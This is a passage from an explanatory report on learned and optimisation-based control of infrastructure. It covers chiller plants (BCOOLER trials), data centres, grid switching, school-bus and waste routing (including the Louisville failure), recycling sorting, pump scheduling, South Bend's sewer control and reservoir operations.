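The ten networks have the same structure but start from different random values and see the data in a different order. They tend to agree about familiar situations and disagree about unfamiliar ones, so the spread of their predictions gives a rough measure of uncertainty. If μ is the average prediction and σ is the standard deviation across the networks, a candidate survives step 3 only if

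μ(reading) + σ(reading) ≤ limit.

Step 4 then picks the survivor with the lowest μ(power) + σ(power). For a constraint that sets a minimum, the test is reversed.

Suppose the supply water must not exceed 45°F. If the networks predict 44.6°F for a candidate with a standard deviation of 0.7°F, the software rejects it, because the sum, 45.3°F, is above the limit. Suppose two other candidates pass. One has a predicted power use of 300 kW with a standard deviation of 5 kW, and the other 296 kW with a standard deviation of 15 kW. Their scores are 305 and 311, so BCOOLER picks the first even though the second has lower predicted power use.

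A controller that always did this would rarely learn about unfamiliar settings, so BCOOLER treats uncertainty about energy use as an advantage in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 a day. The scores in the example become 295 and 281, which favours the second candidate. The software makes a weighted random choice, still only among candidates that passed the constraint check.

BCOOLER's networks retrain every day on the latest data. This is the reinforcement-learning part of the system, because its choices generate the data that shape its later predictions and choices. A plant supplies only about 300 examples a day, one for each five-minute step, so BCOOLER learns slowly compared with software that can train in a simulator.

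### Two trials in commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER for three months at each of two chiller plants, one at a university and the other at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER and the plant's installed rules ran the plant on alternate days, so that both had a similar mix of weather and weekdays. The researchers excluded the two hours after each switch because the plant would still have been responding to the previous controller.

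The researchers also grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the two controllers only within each group. The overall saving was

Σ w(b) · s(b),

where s(b) is the percentage saving in group b and w(b) is the share of time the plant spent in that group. BCOOLER saved about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The readings stayed within their limits about as often as they did under the installed rules.

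This is a much stronger design than Google's before-and-after comparison, although the baseline was a set of tuned rules rather than a human operator. Luo and colleagues argue that BCOOLER would probably save more at an average plant, where nobody has tuned the rules recently. That is plausible, but it suggests that some owners could get part of the saving just by tuning their rules.

Some of the saving came from changing the temperature of the water that carries heat away from the chillers. The installed rules kept this temperature fixed. BCOOLER often lowered it, which used more power in the cooling towers but saved more in the chillers.

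BCOOLER saved less when the weather was hot and the load was high, though it still did better than the rules. This is probably because machines running close to full capacity leave a controller few choices. The overall percentage saved therefore depends on the weather during the trial. A controller that saved 10% in mild hours and 2% in hot ones would save 8% over a season in which three-quarters of the hours were mild, but 4% if only one-quarter were.

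Savings increased during the trials, but the reason isn't clear. Over the same period, the networks gained more data, engineers fixed software faults, and the autumn weather left more room for savings. BCOOLER ran on alternate days at two sites for three months each. That adds up to about three months of operation at one site, which is far too little to measure rare failures.

### What made the live plants difficult

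The early networks that ignored the settings were hard to detect because their forecasts were accurate. The researchers wrote tests that changed one setting at a time and checked the predicted effect against expert knowledge and past data. For instance, running two chillers at low load should use more energy than running one. How well a new version predicted a few dozen such relationships became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy it.

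To pass these tests, the team cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and accepted worse results on ordinary forecasting metrics. These changes were still not enough to pass for some settings, such as the number of pumps. The team eventually trained BCOOLER only on data from its own operation, leaving out about ten times as much data from the installed rules, which hardly varied the settings.

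Engineers also had to revise the managers' constraints during the project. They resolved the conflicts that left BCOOLER with no permitted action, and relaxed other constraints after noticing that the installed rules violated them. The team could not get reliable figures from managers for how bad a small violation would be, which made it hard to weigh violations against energy use.

Sensors also caused problems. Some got stuck on one value, gave physically impossible readings, or used different units from the constraints. Drift, a gradual shift in readings away from the true value, is harder to spot. When a technician recalibrates a drifting sensor, its readings jump even though nothing in the plant has changed, and a controller that learned from the old readings may then predict badly.

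BCOOLER could sometimes learn to compensate for sensor drift. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe, so setting the chiller to 45°F produced a reading of 43°F in the pipe, colder than necessary. BCOOLER learned to raise the setpoint to 47°F, which brought the pipe to its 45°F limit and saved energy.

This worked if the pipe sensor was accurate. If it was reading 2°F too low, the water was actually at 47°F, even though every reading used to check the constraint looked fine. Recalibrating the chiller's sensor could also make the 47°F setpoint violate the constraint until BCOOLER adapted. A learned controller can exploit a measurement error without being able to identify which sensor is wrong, so plants still need people to check the instruments.

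A simulation may contain none of these faults. Guo and colleagues assumed that their controller knew the cooling load, although the plant has no sensor for it. They also trained and tested the controller on the same simulated plant, so the test would not reveal errors in the simulation's equations. Calibrating the simulation with data from a Singapore school campus made it more realistic, but the 8% saving is still a prediction for that campus.

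### Recent field results

Most published controllers for data centres have not been run in a real one. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, found 28 studies of control methods, of which 18 used only simulation and 5 used physical hardware or a working data centre. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the counts may contain errors. Ullah and colleagues also cite a review in which fewer than a quarter of reinforcement-learning studies on building climate control took place in a real building. Trials in real buildings have often been small. Luo and colleagues' examples include a single office room, one floor of an office and the hot-water systems of 20 houses.

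The largest recent saving from a live data centre is 14–21%, which *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* attributes to Zhan and colleagues (2025). They used offline reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from existing records instead of experimenting on the plant. The saving is higher than BCOOLER's, but it comes from a different kind of building, and a comparison would need to account for how well each plant was running beforehand.

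Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report a smaller saving in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, a project of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Several learned controllers train in a digital twin, a software model of the plant that is continuously updated with its sensor readings. The system tries out their proposed actions in the twin, and experts check them before they reach the plant. In case studies on a real data centre's cooling system, it saved up to 4.09% of energy over conventional control, with no breach of the centre's service agreements. That figure is the best case, and the abstract does not specify whether the controller was running the plant when the researchers measured the saving, so it is weaker evidence of live performance than BCOOLER's trials.

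Simulated savings have often been in the same range or higher. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier simulation, based on records from a Singapore computing centre, that reached 15%. Another early study, of a data centre in the tropics, found savings of 5.5% at partial load and 3% at full load, consistent with BCOOLER's smaller savings when machines were working hard. But we can't rank methods by these figures. One review that Ullah and colleagues cite found reported savings of 2% to 89% for machine learning and 5% to 90% for simple rules of thumb. These ranges are so wide that differences in baselines and test conditions could easily account for most of the variation.

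Operators have become more cautious. In an industry survey cited by Zhang and colleagues, 76% of respondents trusted AI to make operating decisions in data centres in 2022, but only 58% did in 2024. The main reasons for the fall were worries about new points of failure and about decisions that staff could not explain.

### Rerouting power by switching substations

Learned controllers have also been popular in research on grid switching. A substation is a junction where lines, power stations and customers connect to metal bars called busbars. Many substations have two busbars, and operators can change how power flows by moving connections from one to the other.

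Suppose two power stations each feed 60 MW into a substation, and two lines carry the power to a city. If everything is on one busbar, the power divides according to the lines' electrical properties, and one line might carry 80 MW and the other 40 MW. If each line's limit is 70 MW, the first is overloaded. The operator can put one station and one line on each busbar, so that each line carries 60 MW. This removes the overload without changing either station's output, but each station now depends on a single line.

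Finding the right switching action is difficult because the number of options grows quickly with the number of connections. A substation with n connections has 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to divide them between two busbars, or 512 for ten connections. Ten such substations have more than 10²⁷ combinations, although many would be useless or unsafe. It is hard for an optimiser to search all of these in a few minutes, but a learned controller can produce a short list based on its training.

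RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, started the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019. Contestants submit an agent that runs a simulated grid in five-minute steps. The agent can switch connections in substations, reconnect lines and change the output of power stations. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, which pushes its power onto other lines and can cause a blackout. The score takes account of energy lost in the lines, the cost of changing power stations' output and the cost of blackouts. In the 2020 contests, an agent that did nothing scored zero, so a positive score meant that an agent did better than leaving the grid alone, but not necessarily better than a trained dispatcher.

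*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* is by the team that won the 2022 contest. Their agent combined learned switching with an optimiser that adjusted power stations' output. In simulation, it kept the grid running longer and at lower cost than an agent that could only adjust output. The team also adapted the agent to advise human operators. They think autonomous use in a real control room is still far off.

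A high simulator score leaves several problems untested. A real substation switch can stick, and a sensor can wrongly indicate that it moved. Frequent switching wears out equipment, and a new layout may interfere with the devices that disconnect faulty lines. The simulated outages may also differ from those on a real grid. An agent in the contest controls the whole grid, whereas real neighbouring operators react to each other. In RAND's simulations, overall performance slipped as more operators adopted AI. Operators can test some of this by running an agent alongside their staff and comparing their proposals, but they cannot observe the consequences of proposals that nobody carries out.

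### Automatic building control in a cold week

Saving energy in many buildings could help the grid as well as the owners. RAND modelled one very cold week in Europe with AI adjusting the heating and cooling of commercial and industrial buildings. In the model, the grid's energy reserves more than doubled and average costs fell by about 10%. Using AI to shift demand to cheaper hours, for example by delaying a washing machine until the evening, increased reserves and smoothed demand but had little effect on prices. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

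A modest cut in demand can have a large effect, partly because operators turn down the most expensive power stations first. For example, if one plant supplies 100 MW at $20/MWh and another supplies 50 MW at $50/MWh, the total cost is $4,500 an hour. If demand falls by 10 MW, the cost drops to $4,000 an hour, so a cut of about 7% in demand lowers the cost by 11%. If the two plants could produce at most 158 MW between them, the same cut would more than double spare capacity, from 8 MW to 18 MW.

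van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024), in *The use of AI for improving energy security*, describe RAND's research on such applications, which used a power-system model called PyPSA. They found that combining several applications would not necessarily improve energy security across the board. They also caution that limitations in their approach may explain why they found no benefit from AI on the grid's side of the electricity meter.

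The cold-week result is an estimate, not a measurement, of what building controllers could do for a grid. It depends on how much energy they would save when heating systems are under the most strain. BCOOLER's trials tested cooling in milder seasons, and its savings shrank as the load rose. Heating equipment may behave differently, but a utility would need winter trials before relying on these savings instead of a power station.

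## Waste collection and sorting

A city's waste service has a limited number of lorries and crews and thousands of places to visit, so its costs depend heavily on which lorry goes where and in what order. Choosing those routes is the vehicle routing problem. If d(i,j) is the distance from stop i to stop j, the task is to

minimise Σ d(i,j), summed over every leg that a lorry drives,

subject to these constraints:

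- One lorry visits each stop, and every route starts and ends at the depot.
- Σ q(i) ≤ Q on each route, where q(i) is the waste at stop i and Q is the lorry's capacity.
- a(i) ≤ t(i) ≤ b(i), so the crew starts work at stop i within its time window.
- t(j) ≥ t(i) + s(i) + τ(i,j) if the lorry goes from i to j, where s(i) is the time the crew needs at stop i and τ(i,j) is the driving time.
- Each route fits within the crew's working hours.

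*Routes planning in a condominium company using mathematical optimization* (2026) explains that time windows can be hard or soft. If a market street has a hard window, a lorry that arrives early must wait, and a plan in which it arrives late is invalid. A soft window allows lateness at a penalty. Planners can handle a lunch break by adding an imaginary stop with its own time window.

Waste collection involves several versions of the routing problem, according to *On green routing and scheduling problem* (2012). Shops and offices may need collection within set time windows. Other rounds have to cover whole streets rather than separate points, and lorries that carry very large containers shuttle between customers and a disposal site.

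One lorry can visit 20 stops in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and a city also has to decide which lorry takes which stop. Mixed-integer programming can find the best routes for small cases and prove that they are the best, but large cases usually take too long. Planners therefore use heuristics, which find good routes quickly without that proof. *A capacitated multi-vehicle covering tour problem on a road network* (2022) recommends a heuristic for real waste rounds, after tests with a three-hour limit on each calculation.

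### The savings rule

A simple heuristic starts by giving every stop its own trip from the depot, then joins trips together. Suppose stop A is 10 km from the depot, stop B is 12 km away, and the two are 5 km apart. Separate trips take 2 × 10 + 2 × 12 = 44 km. One trip to both takes 10 + 5 + 12 = 27 km, which saves 17 km. In general, joining stops i and j saves

d(0,i) + d(0,j) − d(i,j),

where 0 is the depot. The software ranks all the possible savings and makes the largest one first, then the next largest, skipping any that would overload a lorry, miss a time window or exceed the crew's hours.

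Taking the largest saving first can lead to a poor plan. Suppose a lorry can hold the waste from only two stops, and stops C, A, B and D lie in that order along a straight road, with gaps of 5, 5 and 8 km. C and D are each 10 km from the depot by other roads. Taking the largest saving first means joining A and B, which saves 17 km but leaves C and D to share a trip that saves only 2 km, for a total of 19 km. Joining C with A and B with D would save 15 + 14 = 29 km. Routing software therefore usually then swaps stops between routes and keeps any swap that helps.

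Changing the constraints on a collection route can matter as much as improving the search for the best one. In the covering-tour study's calculations for real road networks, letting the lorry stop within 50 metres of each home cut collection time by around 30% compared with door-to-door collection. Raising the limit to 100 and then 150 metres brought further gains of around 20% and 10%. But the objective function included only the lorry's time, not the residents' extra walking.

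### Louisville's school buses

School districts face much the same routing problem, since buses must collect children and keep to school start and end times. Jefferson County Public Schools, which serves Louisville, Kentucky, hired the routing company AlphaRoute in 2021 because it was short of bus drivers. The new routes began on 9 August 2023, the first day of the school year. Some pupils got home at nearly 10 p.m., according to *JCPS responds to audit that blamed district, bus route service* by the local broadcaster WDRB. The district then cancelled school for a week, WDRB reports.

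The district hired a consultancy to investigate. Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program* found that 68% of the morning arrivals in the buses' GPS records came after the school bell. Some of these may be false readings, because the district had not properly set up the GPS boundaries around its schools. The share of late arrivals rose from 45% at schools that started at 7:40 to 82% at those that started at 9:40. One would expect this if buses had too little time between runs, because a bus that finishes its first run late starts the next one late.

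Before planning began, AlphaRoute sent the district a list of questions about how the buses should run. Prismatic Services reproduces both the district's answers and the company's later notes, which differ from each other in ways that removed much of the slack.

| Setting | District's answer | AlphaRoute's note |
|---|---|---|
| Time at each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each pupil | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
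| Arrival before the opening bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Wait at a school before the next run | Probably 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |

Suppose a run has 12 stops and 40 pupils. By the district's figures, boarding takes 12 × 60 + 40 × 10 = 1,120 seconds, or nearly 19 minutes. By AlphaRoute's, it takes just over 9. If the district was right, the bus would lose more than 9 minutes on each run. Most buses had three morning runs, so a bus with three runs like this one would end the morning 28 minutes behind unless it could make up time between them.

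The question marks suggest that the district didn't know its own boarding times. Timing boarding with a stopwatch for a few hours would have helped more than a better solver. The changes to the timings all made the plan tighter, but AlphaRoute also lowered the number of older pupils per bus, which did not.

The algorithm's faults are hard to separate from those of its instructions. The district had asked for less crowded buses and shorter rides as well as greater efficiency, but AlphaRoute's notes listed "reduce bus count" first and omitted crowding and ride length. The plan used fewer buses, about 567 compared with 770 routes in 2021–22. But it also sent single buses to several schools with the same start time, placed stops where children had to cross large roads without a crosswalk, and sent some buses into Indiana and back. Total mileage was 45% higher in December 2023 than a year earlier,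 although changes such as reduced use of transfer depots probably contributed.

The district's data also had gaps. It counted its bus passengers only once a year and otherwise relied on what one of its leaders called "gut feeling". AlphaRoute appears to have received a list of everyone eligible for a bus, but no estimate of how many would ride. The auditors also found that the routes omitted most pupils at two schools and about 1,500 others who had permission to stay at their old schools.

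These gaps matter because a plan with few buses might still have worked. Anne Arundel County in Maryland had slightly more eligible pupils than Louisville and a larger area, yet it used 519 buses, compared with Louisville's 554 on a typical morning. The county had studied how many pupils actually rode, and it assigned some buses more pupils than they could hold because it knew many would not ride. The comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that better data could have given Louisville some slack without more drivers.

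The district had staffing problems beyond the driver shortage. It largely excluded its own transport department from the planning, partly because some staff thought the department's specialists lacked experience or would not be objective. Those specialists spotted problems once they saw the routes in mid-July, then worked 35 days in a row trying to fix them, with little training in AlphaRoute's software. Many afternoon runs no longer matched the morning ones, so a coordinator who added a missing child to one run often could not tell which colleague handled the child's other run. Drivers received route sheets of more than 30 pages instead of about 12.

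The rollout left no time for these repairs. The final routes arrived around 17 July, 23 days before school started, although the district normally aimed to finish by 1 July. Its agreement with AlphaRoute set no delivery date. The district had also abandoned a plan to start with a few schools, and changed school assignments, start times and routes all at once. Several days before term, its leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20–30 minutes late. Prismatic Services' *Findings Regarding JCPS Transportation Efficiency and Effectiveness* (2024), a presentation to state legislators, also reports little evidence of active project management.

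AlphaRoute disputes much of this account. Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024) describes a 16-page response in which the company denies overlooking the two schools. The company says it delivered a final plan in May and that the district asked for a new one in June, with new data. It also accuses the auditors of a conflict of interest because they advise districts on bus routing. The lead auditor replied that the May files were incomplete and were meant only for checking stop locations. The district accepted nearly all of the audit's recommendations but rejected a claim that its staff had not been working on rerouting (Louisville Public Media, 2024).

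AlphaRoute also blamed about 5,000 stops that the district had added without always updating travel times, which would have made buses late. However, the audit's estimates of the stops needed to fix omissions and other faults in the original plan also total about 5,000, so the district may have had little choice but to add them. The trouble continued after everyone had learned the routes. In a survey that began that December, 76% of school principals rated transport worse than the year before. Service had not been good under the old routes either, since 77% said that some buses had typically been missing at dismissal time.

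### Collecting bins when they are full

Most waste services visit bins on a fixed timetable, so crews empty some that are nearly empty and reach others after they have overflowed. Collection on demand uses sensors or forecasts to decide which bins to visit. A common sensor sits under the lid, sends out a pulse of ultrasound and times the echo to measure the distance to the waste. If E is the distance in an empty bin, F is the distance in a full one and d is the current reading, the bin is

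(E − d) / (E − F)

full. With E at 120 cm, F at 20 cm and a reading of 50 cm, it is 70% full. *CleanCity-BinSense* (2026), a low-cost prototype designed for cities such as Dhaka, uses this kind of calculation and had an average error of 0.38 cm in hardware tests. Real bins are harder to measure, because one box wedged under the sensor can make a half-empty bin look full.

A forecast uses a bin's current level to estimate its chance of overflowing. Suppose the amount a bin gains each day is normally distributed and independent of other days, with a mean of 10 percentage points and a standard deviation of 10 points. A bin that is 70% full then has about a 2% chance of being over capacity tomorrow and a 24% chance the day after. A fixed threshold doesn't account for how quickly each bin fills. *BIN-CT* (2018), for example, forecasts fill levels and suggests collecting containers above 80%, but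 a fast-filling bin at 75% may need a visit sooner than a slow one at 85%.

A simple rule sends a lorry when the expected cost of an overflow exceeds the cost of a visit. If a visit costs $15, an overflow costs $150 and p is the chance of an overflow before the next opportunity to collect, the lorry should go when

p × 150 > 15,

or when p is above 10%. In the example, the bin can wait if a lorry could come tomorrow, but needs a visit now if the next chance is in two days.

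The rule assumes that the cost of a visit is fixed, but it depends on the rest of the route. In the savings example, a special trip to stop B adds 24 km, but including B in a trip that already goes to A adds only 7 km. Lorry capacity and crew hours can also prevent a visit, especially after a holiday, when many bins fill at once. An overflow outside a food market may do more harm than one on a quiet street, and food waste can smell long before its bin is full.

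The rule also holds only if skipping a visit saves its whole cost, as it does when a lorry will empty the bin on the next scheduled day anyway. With a fully flexible schedule, waiting only postpones the visit. If a bin needs emptying about every eight days, one day's delay saves roughly an eighth of the cost of a visit, or $1.88. The threshold then falls from 10% to about 1.25%, and a service that kept using 10% would let too many bins overflow.

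### What field trials have measured

*Waste management 2.0 leveraging internet of things* (Addas, Khan and Naseer, 2024) reports pilot studies at 10 locations in Lahore, Pakistan, where sensors and routing software improved route efficiency by 32% and cut fuel use by 29% compared with conventional collection. The figures come from academics rather than a vendor, but the researchers were testing their own system. The headline results also omit overflows and missed collections, so the shorter routes may have left more full bins behind.

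*Smart Waste Collection System with Low Consumption LoRaWAN Nodes and Route Optimization* found a similar saving for the Salamanca region of Spain, with distance cut by an average of 28% compared with fixed collection. This result comes from a simulation, so it is not a second field success.

Shortening a collection route may not cut fuel use by the same proportion. In *Fuel consumption rate and emissions variability in waste collection services routes*, Sousa, Drumond and Meireles (2023) found that fuel use per kilometre or per tonne varied by place and time in Cascais, Portugal. A lorry also uses fuel to stop, start, lift bins and compact waste, and a shorter route with the same number of full bins requires the same amount of lifting. A trial should therefore measure fuel use directly.

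Drivers can provide some of the same information as sensors. *Comparison of different waste bin monitoring approaches* (Brouwer, Barbosa-Póvoa and colleagues, 2023) studied four recycling bins in Coimbra, Portugal, for seven months in 2019. Each bin had an ultrasonic sensor, and drivers also recorded the bin's fill level to the nearest quarter whenever they passed, usually every three to five days. Drivers already recorded levels as part of their job, but the company had not been using the data.

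The researchers fitted a forecasting model to the first 75% of the observations and tested it on the rest. They calculated how many collections and overflows each method would produce at different levels of caution. Combining drivers' observations with the forecast would have led to considerably fewer of both than the company's existing practice. The calculation used real data, but the researchers did not change the actual rounds, and the four bins were on one street and filled at a steady rate. Still, the result gives waste services a good reason to try a forecast based on drivers' notes before buying thousands of sensors. Such a forecast would also be a fairer baseline for a sensor trial than a fixed timetable, which doesn't use what the drivers already know.

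### Sorting by camera, robot arm and air jet

At a recycling plant, a conveyor belt carries mixed waste past sorters. In an automated line, a camera photographs the belt and a classifier, which is a learned model, estimates which category each item belongs to. A robot arm then picks out the target items, or a jet of air blows them into a separate chute. The arm or jet must be timed to the moving belt. If the camera is 60 cm before the jet and the belt moves at 3 metres a second, the jet must fire 0.2 seconds after the item passes the camera. Firing 0.02 seconds early or late misses the target by 6 cm.

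Two measures describe the result:

purity = target material in the output / all material in the output

recovery = target material in the output / target material in the input.

The classifier gives each item a probability of being the target, such as a plastic bottle, and the plant chooses how high that probability must be before the machine acts. A stricter threshold reduces contamination but makes the machine miss more of the target.

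| Threshold | Bottles in the output | Other material in the output | Purity | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 150 kg | 3 kg | 98% | 75% |
| Medium | 180 kg | 12 kg | 94% | 90% |
| Lenient | 194 kg | 50 kg | 80% | 97% |

The best confidence threshold depends on prices. If a correctly sorted bottle earns 2 cents and a wrong item costs 8 cents in lost value, the machine should act when p × 2 > (1 − p) × 8, where p is the probability that it is right. That means acting when it is more than 80% sure. The threshold would need to be much higher if the buyer rejected contaminated bales altogether.

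Recovery and purity can each be misleading when reported alone. If target material made up 20% of what was on the belt, a machine that sent everything to the output would have 100% recovery but only 20% purity. In a presentation to US mayors, the sorting company AMP (2025) gives a recovery rate of 99% and uptime of 92.5% for its work at a waste transfer station. These are the vendor's own figures, and judging how well the system sorts would also require a purity figure from the same period. Paid vendor content in Waste Management World gives a 99% purity figure for Sherbourne Recycling in the English West Midlands, but this is a design goal for the plant's target materials, not evidence of performance.

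Robot arms are also limited by speed. According to Recycling Today, the robot maker Glacier says its machines recognise more than 30 materials and sort 45 items a minute. Staub (2025), in *Seattle MRF rolls out robotic sorting and AI analytics*, confirms that a Seattle-area plant has installed them, but that doesn't show how well they perform. If each item weighs 30 grams, 45 a minute is 81 kg an hour. Sherbourne's designers planned for 47.5 tonnes an hour, so robots at that speed could pick out only a small part of the flow. They make more sense for valuable items that other machines have missed.

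The best independent evidence is less favourable to robots than the vendors' claims. *Robotic Sorting and Artificial Intelligence in Material Recovery Facilities* (Haldankar and Schumacher, 2026, in *Waste Management*) draws on a review of recent research and interviews with people in the industry. It found that companies were moving away from robots because of problems with speed, reliability and grippers, and were increasingly using AI detection on its own to check quality and monitor the plant. The interviews suggest that recognising waste has become easier for machines than picking it up, but they cannot measure how robots compare with hand sorters. That would require testing both on the same material with the same purity target.

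Batteries need a separate test because a damaged lithium battery can start a fire, yet batteries weigh so little that missing a few barely changes a plant's purity or recovery figures. A plant that received 1,000 batteries a month and removed 95% of them would still send 50 a month towards its crushing and baling machines. A camera also cannot see a battery inside a toy or a closed bag, so a plant would need other detectors and fire protection however accurate its classifier.

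Even perfect sorting would raise the share of recyclable material that is recycled in the United States by at most about three percentage points, because most of this material never reaches a sorting plant. The Recycling Partnership, a US non-profit, estimates that only 21% of recyclable material is captured and processed and that 3% is lost at sorting plants, according to Resource Recycling.

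## Water networks and traffic signals

A water company has more freedom over timing than a waste service because it can store what it delivers. Its pumps lift treated water into tanks on high ground, and customers draw from the tanks at any hour. The company can therefore pump when electricity is cheap, as long as the tanks never run too low. Sewers, reservoirs and road junctions present a similar problem, because water or cars build up and somebody has to decide when to let them through.

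### Pump scheduling

Suppose a water company must run a 500 kW pump for 10 hours a day, and electricity costs $0.08/kWh for eight hours at night and $0.20/kWh for the other 16. If the company spreads the running time evenly over the day, it uses a third of the 5,000 kWh at the cheap rate and pays $800. If it runs the pump for all eight cheap hours and only two expensive ones, it pays 4,000 × $0.08 + 1,000 × $0.20 = $520, which is 35% less.

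The cheaper schedule leaves the tank lower for much of the day. Suppose the pump delivers 1,200 cubic metres an hour, customers use a steady 500 and the tank holds 8,000. With even pumping, the tank stays nearly full. With the cheaper schedule, it is full at 6 a.m. but down to 2,400 cubic metres by 10 p.m. If the main from the pump burst then, the tank could supply customers for less than five hours, compared with about 16 under even pumping. Firefighters would also have less water.

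Pump-scheduling software chooses x(t), the share of each hour that the pump runs, to

minimise Σ 500 · c(t) · x(t),

subject to V(t+1) = V(t) + 1,200 · x(t) − d(t) and R ≤ V(t) ≤ 8,000.

Here c is the electricity price, d is demand, V is the volume in the tank and R is the reserve that must always remain. The tank must also end the day as full as it began, or the software would save money by draining it.

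Raising the reserve, R, from 2,400 to 4,000 cubic metres would move 80 minutes of pumping into expensive hours and increase the daily cost to $600. The reserve's shadow price is therefore 5 cents a day per cubic metre. The software can calculate that price, but people have to decide whether the extra protection is worth it.

A simple timer could save the full $280 in this example. Software has an advantage when prices and demand change from day to day, because it can keep revising the schedule with model-predictive control. A fair trial would compare the software with a well-set timer rather than with pumping at a steady rate.

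### Storing stormwater in sewers

A combined sewer carries rainwater and sewage in the same pipes. Local sewers feed a large pipe called an interceptor, which leads to the treatment plant. When heavy rain fills the pipes, the excess spills into a river so that it doesn't back up into homes.

Fixed openings usually limit how much each local sewer can send to the interceptor. Suppose an interceptor can carry 10 million gallons a day and serves two districts, each through an opening that admits 5 million. If a storm produces 8 million gallons a day in the east and 2 million in the west, the eastern district overflows at 3 million gallons a day while 30% of the interceptor's capacity goes unused. A movable gate could let more of the eastern flow through and prevent the overflow. Gates can also hold water back in a half-empty pipe until the storm passes.

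South Bend, Indiana, was an early adopter of this method, called real-time control. Landers (2021) describes a network of about 160 sensors, including seven rain gauges. The city installed its first sensors in 2008 and began adding automated valves in 2010. A computer model of the sewers combines rainfall readings with weather forecasts to simulate scenarios that inform the control system's decisions. The sensors report depth and flow every five minutes, according to Notre Dame Magazine. Operators can override the system at any time, according to Grading & Excavation Contractor's *The City of South Bend Gets Smart*.

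Notre Dame Magazine reports that overflows fell from more than 2 billion gallons a year to roughly 400 million, even as rainfall increased. The City of South Bend's *Wastewater* reports a reduction of over 75%, or more than 1.5 billion gallons a year.

Other accounts imply different starting points. Xylem, which now owns the system's developer, EmNet, reports in its case study *City of South Bend* that overflow fell by 80%, or roughly 1 billion gallons. That implies an original overflow of only 1.25 billion gallons. EPA, the US environmental regulator, reports a reduction of about the same volume but puts it at more than 70%, which implies an original overflow of around 1.4 billion. The measurements are partly estimates because the city meters only its five largest outfalls in wet weather and estimates the rest from rainfall, according to its *South Bend Combined Sewer Overflow Public Notification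 Plan*.

### How much of the reduction came from control

In its headline, Xylem credits "smart sewer" technology with the whole reduction, but South Bend was also rebuilding its sewers. The first phase cost nearly $150 million and included separating some combined sewers so that rainwater has its own pipes. Landers reports that the money also paid for upgrades to the treatment plant.

The clearest estimate of the effect of control alone is a forecast in *Getting More out of the Same Old Pipes* (Ruggaber, Henthorn and Radcliff, 2011) that automatic control at nine points would reduce annual overflow by more than 200 million gallons, or 23%. The City of South Bend expected a $6 million investment in sensors and valves to improve performance by 25%.

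A reduction of 200 million gallons would be about 13% of the 1.5 billion the city reports. The control system may have prevented more overflow than that, since Grading & Excavation Contractor says it exceeded its original projections. But even twice the forecast would account for only about a quarter of the total reduction. The forecast also implies a starting point of about 870 million gallons a year, not 2 billion. Construction and better maintenance may have removed much of the overflow before the forecast, or the two figures may come from different methods.

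A before-and-after comparison also depends on how well the old system worked. *Quantifying the true potential of Real Time Control in urban drainage systems* (van der Werf, Kapelan and Langeveld, 2021) proposes comparing real-time control with the best possible fixed settings instead. In South Bend, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amended Consent Decree* (2021), the legal settlement that sets the city's obligations, acknowledges that most existing regulators were not built to capture as much stormwater as possible. Simulations for the settlement suggest that enlarging some openings and adjusting some barriers would significantly reduce overflows. A one-time adjustment might therefore have provided some of the benefit of moving gates.

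Evaluations elsewhere have similar weaknesses. *Performance evaluation of real time control in urban wastewater systems in practice* reviewed the literature and found that studies often omitted uncertainty and covered limited periods. A few unusually dry years could easily make a control system look successful.

The sensor data may have saved South Bend more money than the valves did. According to Landers, the original construction plan relied on inaccurate data, and many of its largest structures were the wrong size. Years of measurements helped engineers replace the remaining $713 million of work with a $276 million plan.

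That plan still requires the city to build at least 12.6 million gallons of storage and increase the treatment plant's peak capacity from 77 million to 100 million gallons a day. With these additions and more automated gates, the settlement projects less than 800,000 gallons of untreated overflow in a typical year. The construction is needed because automated control can only use spare space in existing pipes. ABC57's *"Smart sewers" averted a pollution crisis for South Bend* reports that sewers backed up and streets flooded in one extreme storm. It also reports that the system largely kept sewage out of the river, but the expert it quotes is EmNet's president.

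New drainage can also make an existing control strategy less effective. Van der Werf, Kapelan and Langeveld (2023), in *The impact of blue-green infrastructure and urban area densification on the performance*, simulated changes in cities and found that adding sustainable drainage, such as rain gardens, could leave strategies far from optimal. This is a form of distribution shift. They recommend reviewing control strategies regularly. South Bend is adding some sustainable drainage.

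### Letting forecasts guide reservoir releases

A reservoir needs empty space to catch a flood but stored water to get through a drought. Lake Mendocino, in northern California, serves both purposes and can hold 122,400 acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres). Its original rules reserve up to 54,000 acre-feet for floods in winter and 11,400 in summer, according to the *FIRO PVA Executive Summary* from CW3E, a weather research centre at the University of California San Diego.

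These rules follow a "guide curve" based on past weather, according to CW3E's *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment*. Operators may therefore have to release water in a dry winter even when no storm is coming. Forecast-informed reservoir operations let them keep some of that water while the forecast is dry and release it before a storm.

How much extra water they can safely keep depends on how quickly they can get rid of it. Suppose a storm will bring 30,000 acre-feet to a reservoir with 20,000 of empty space, and operators can release 4,000 a day beforehand without causing a flood downstream. They need two and a half days to make room for the other 10,000. One day's warning would leave them 6,000 acre-feet short. If they release 10,000 and the storm misses, they have lost that water for the summer. As a rough rule,

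extra water stored ≤ safe daily release × days of reliable warning.

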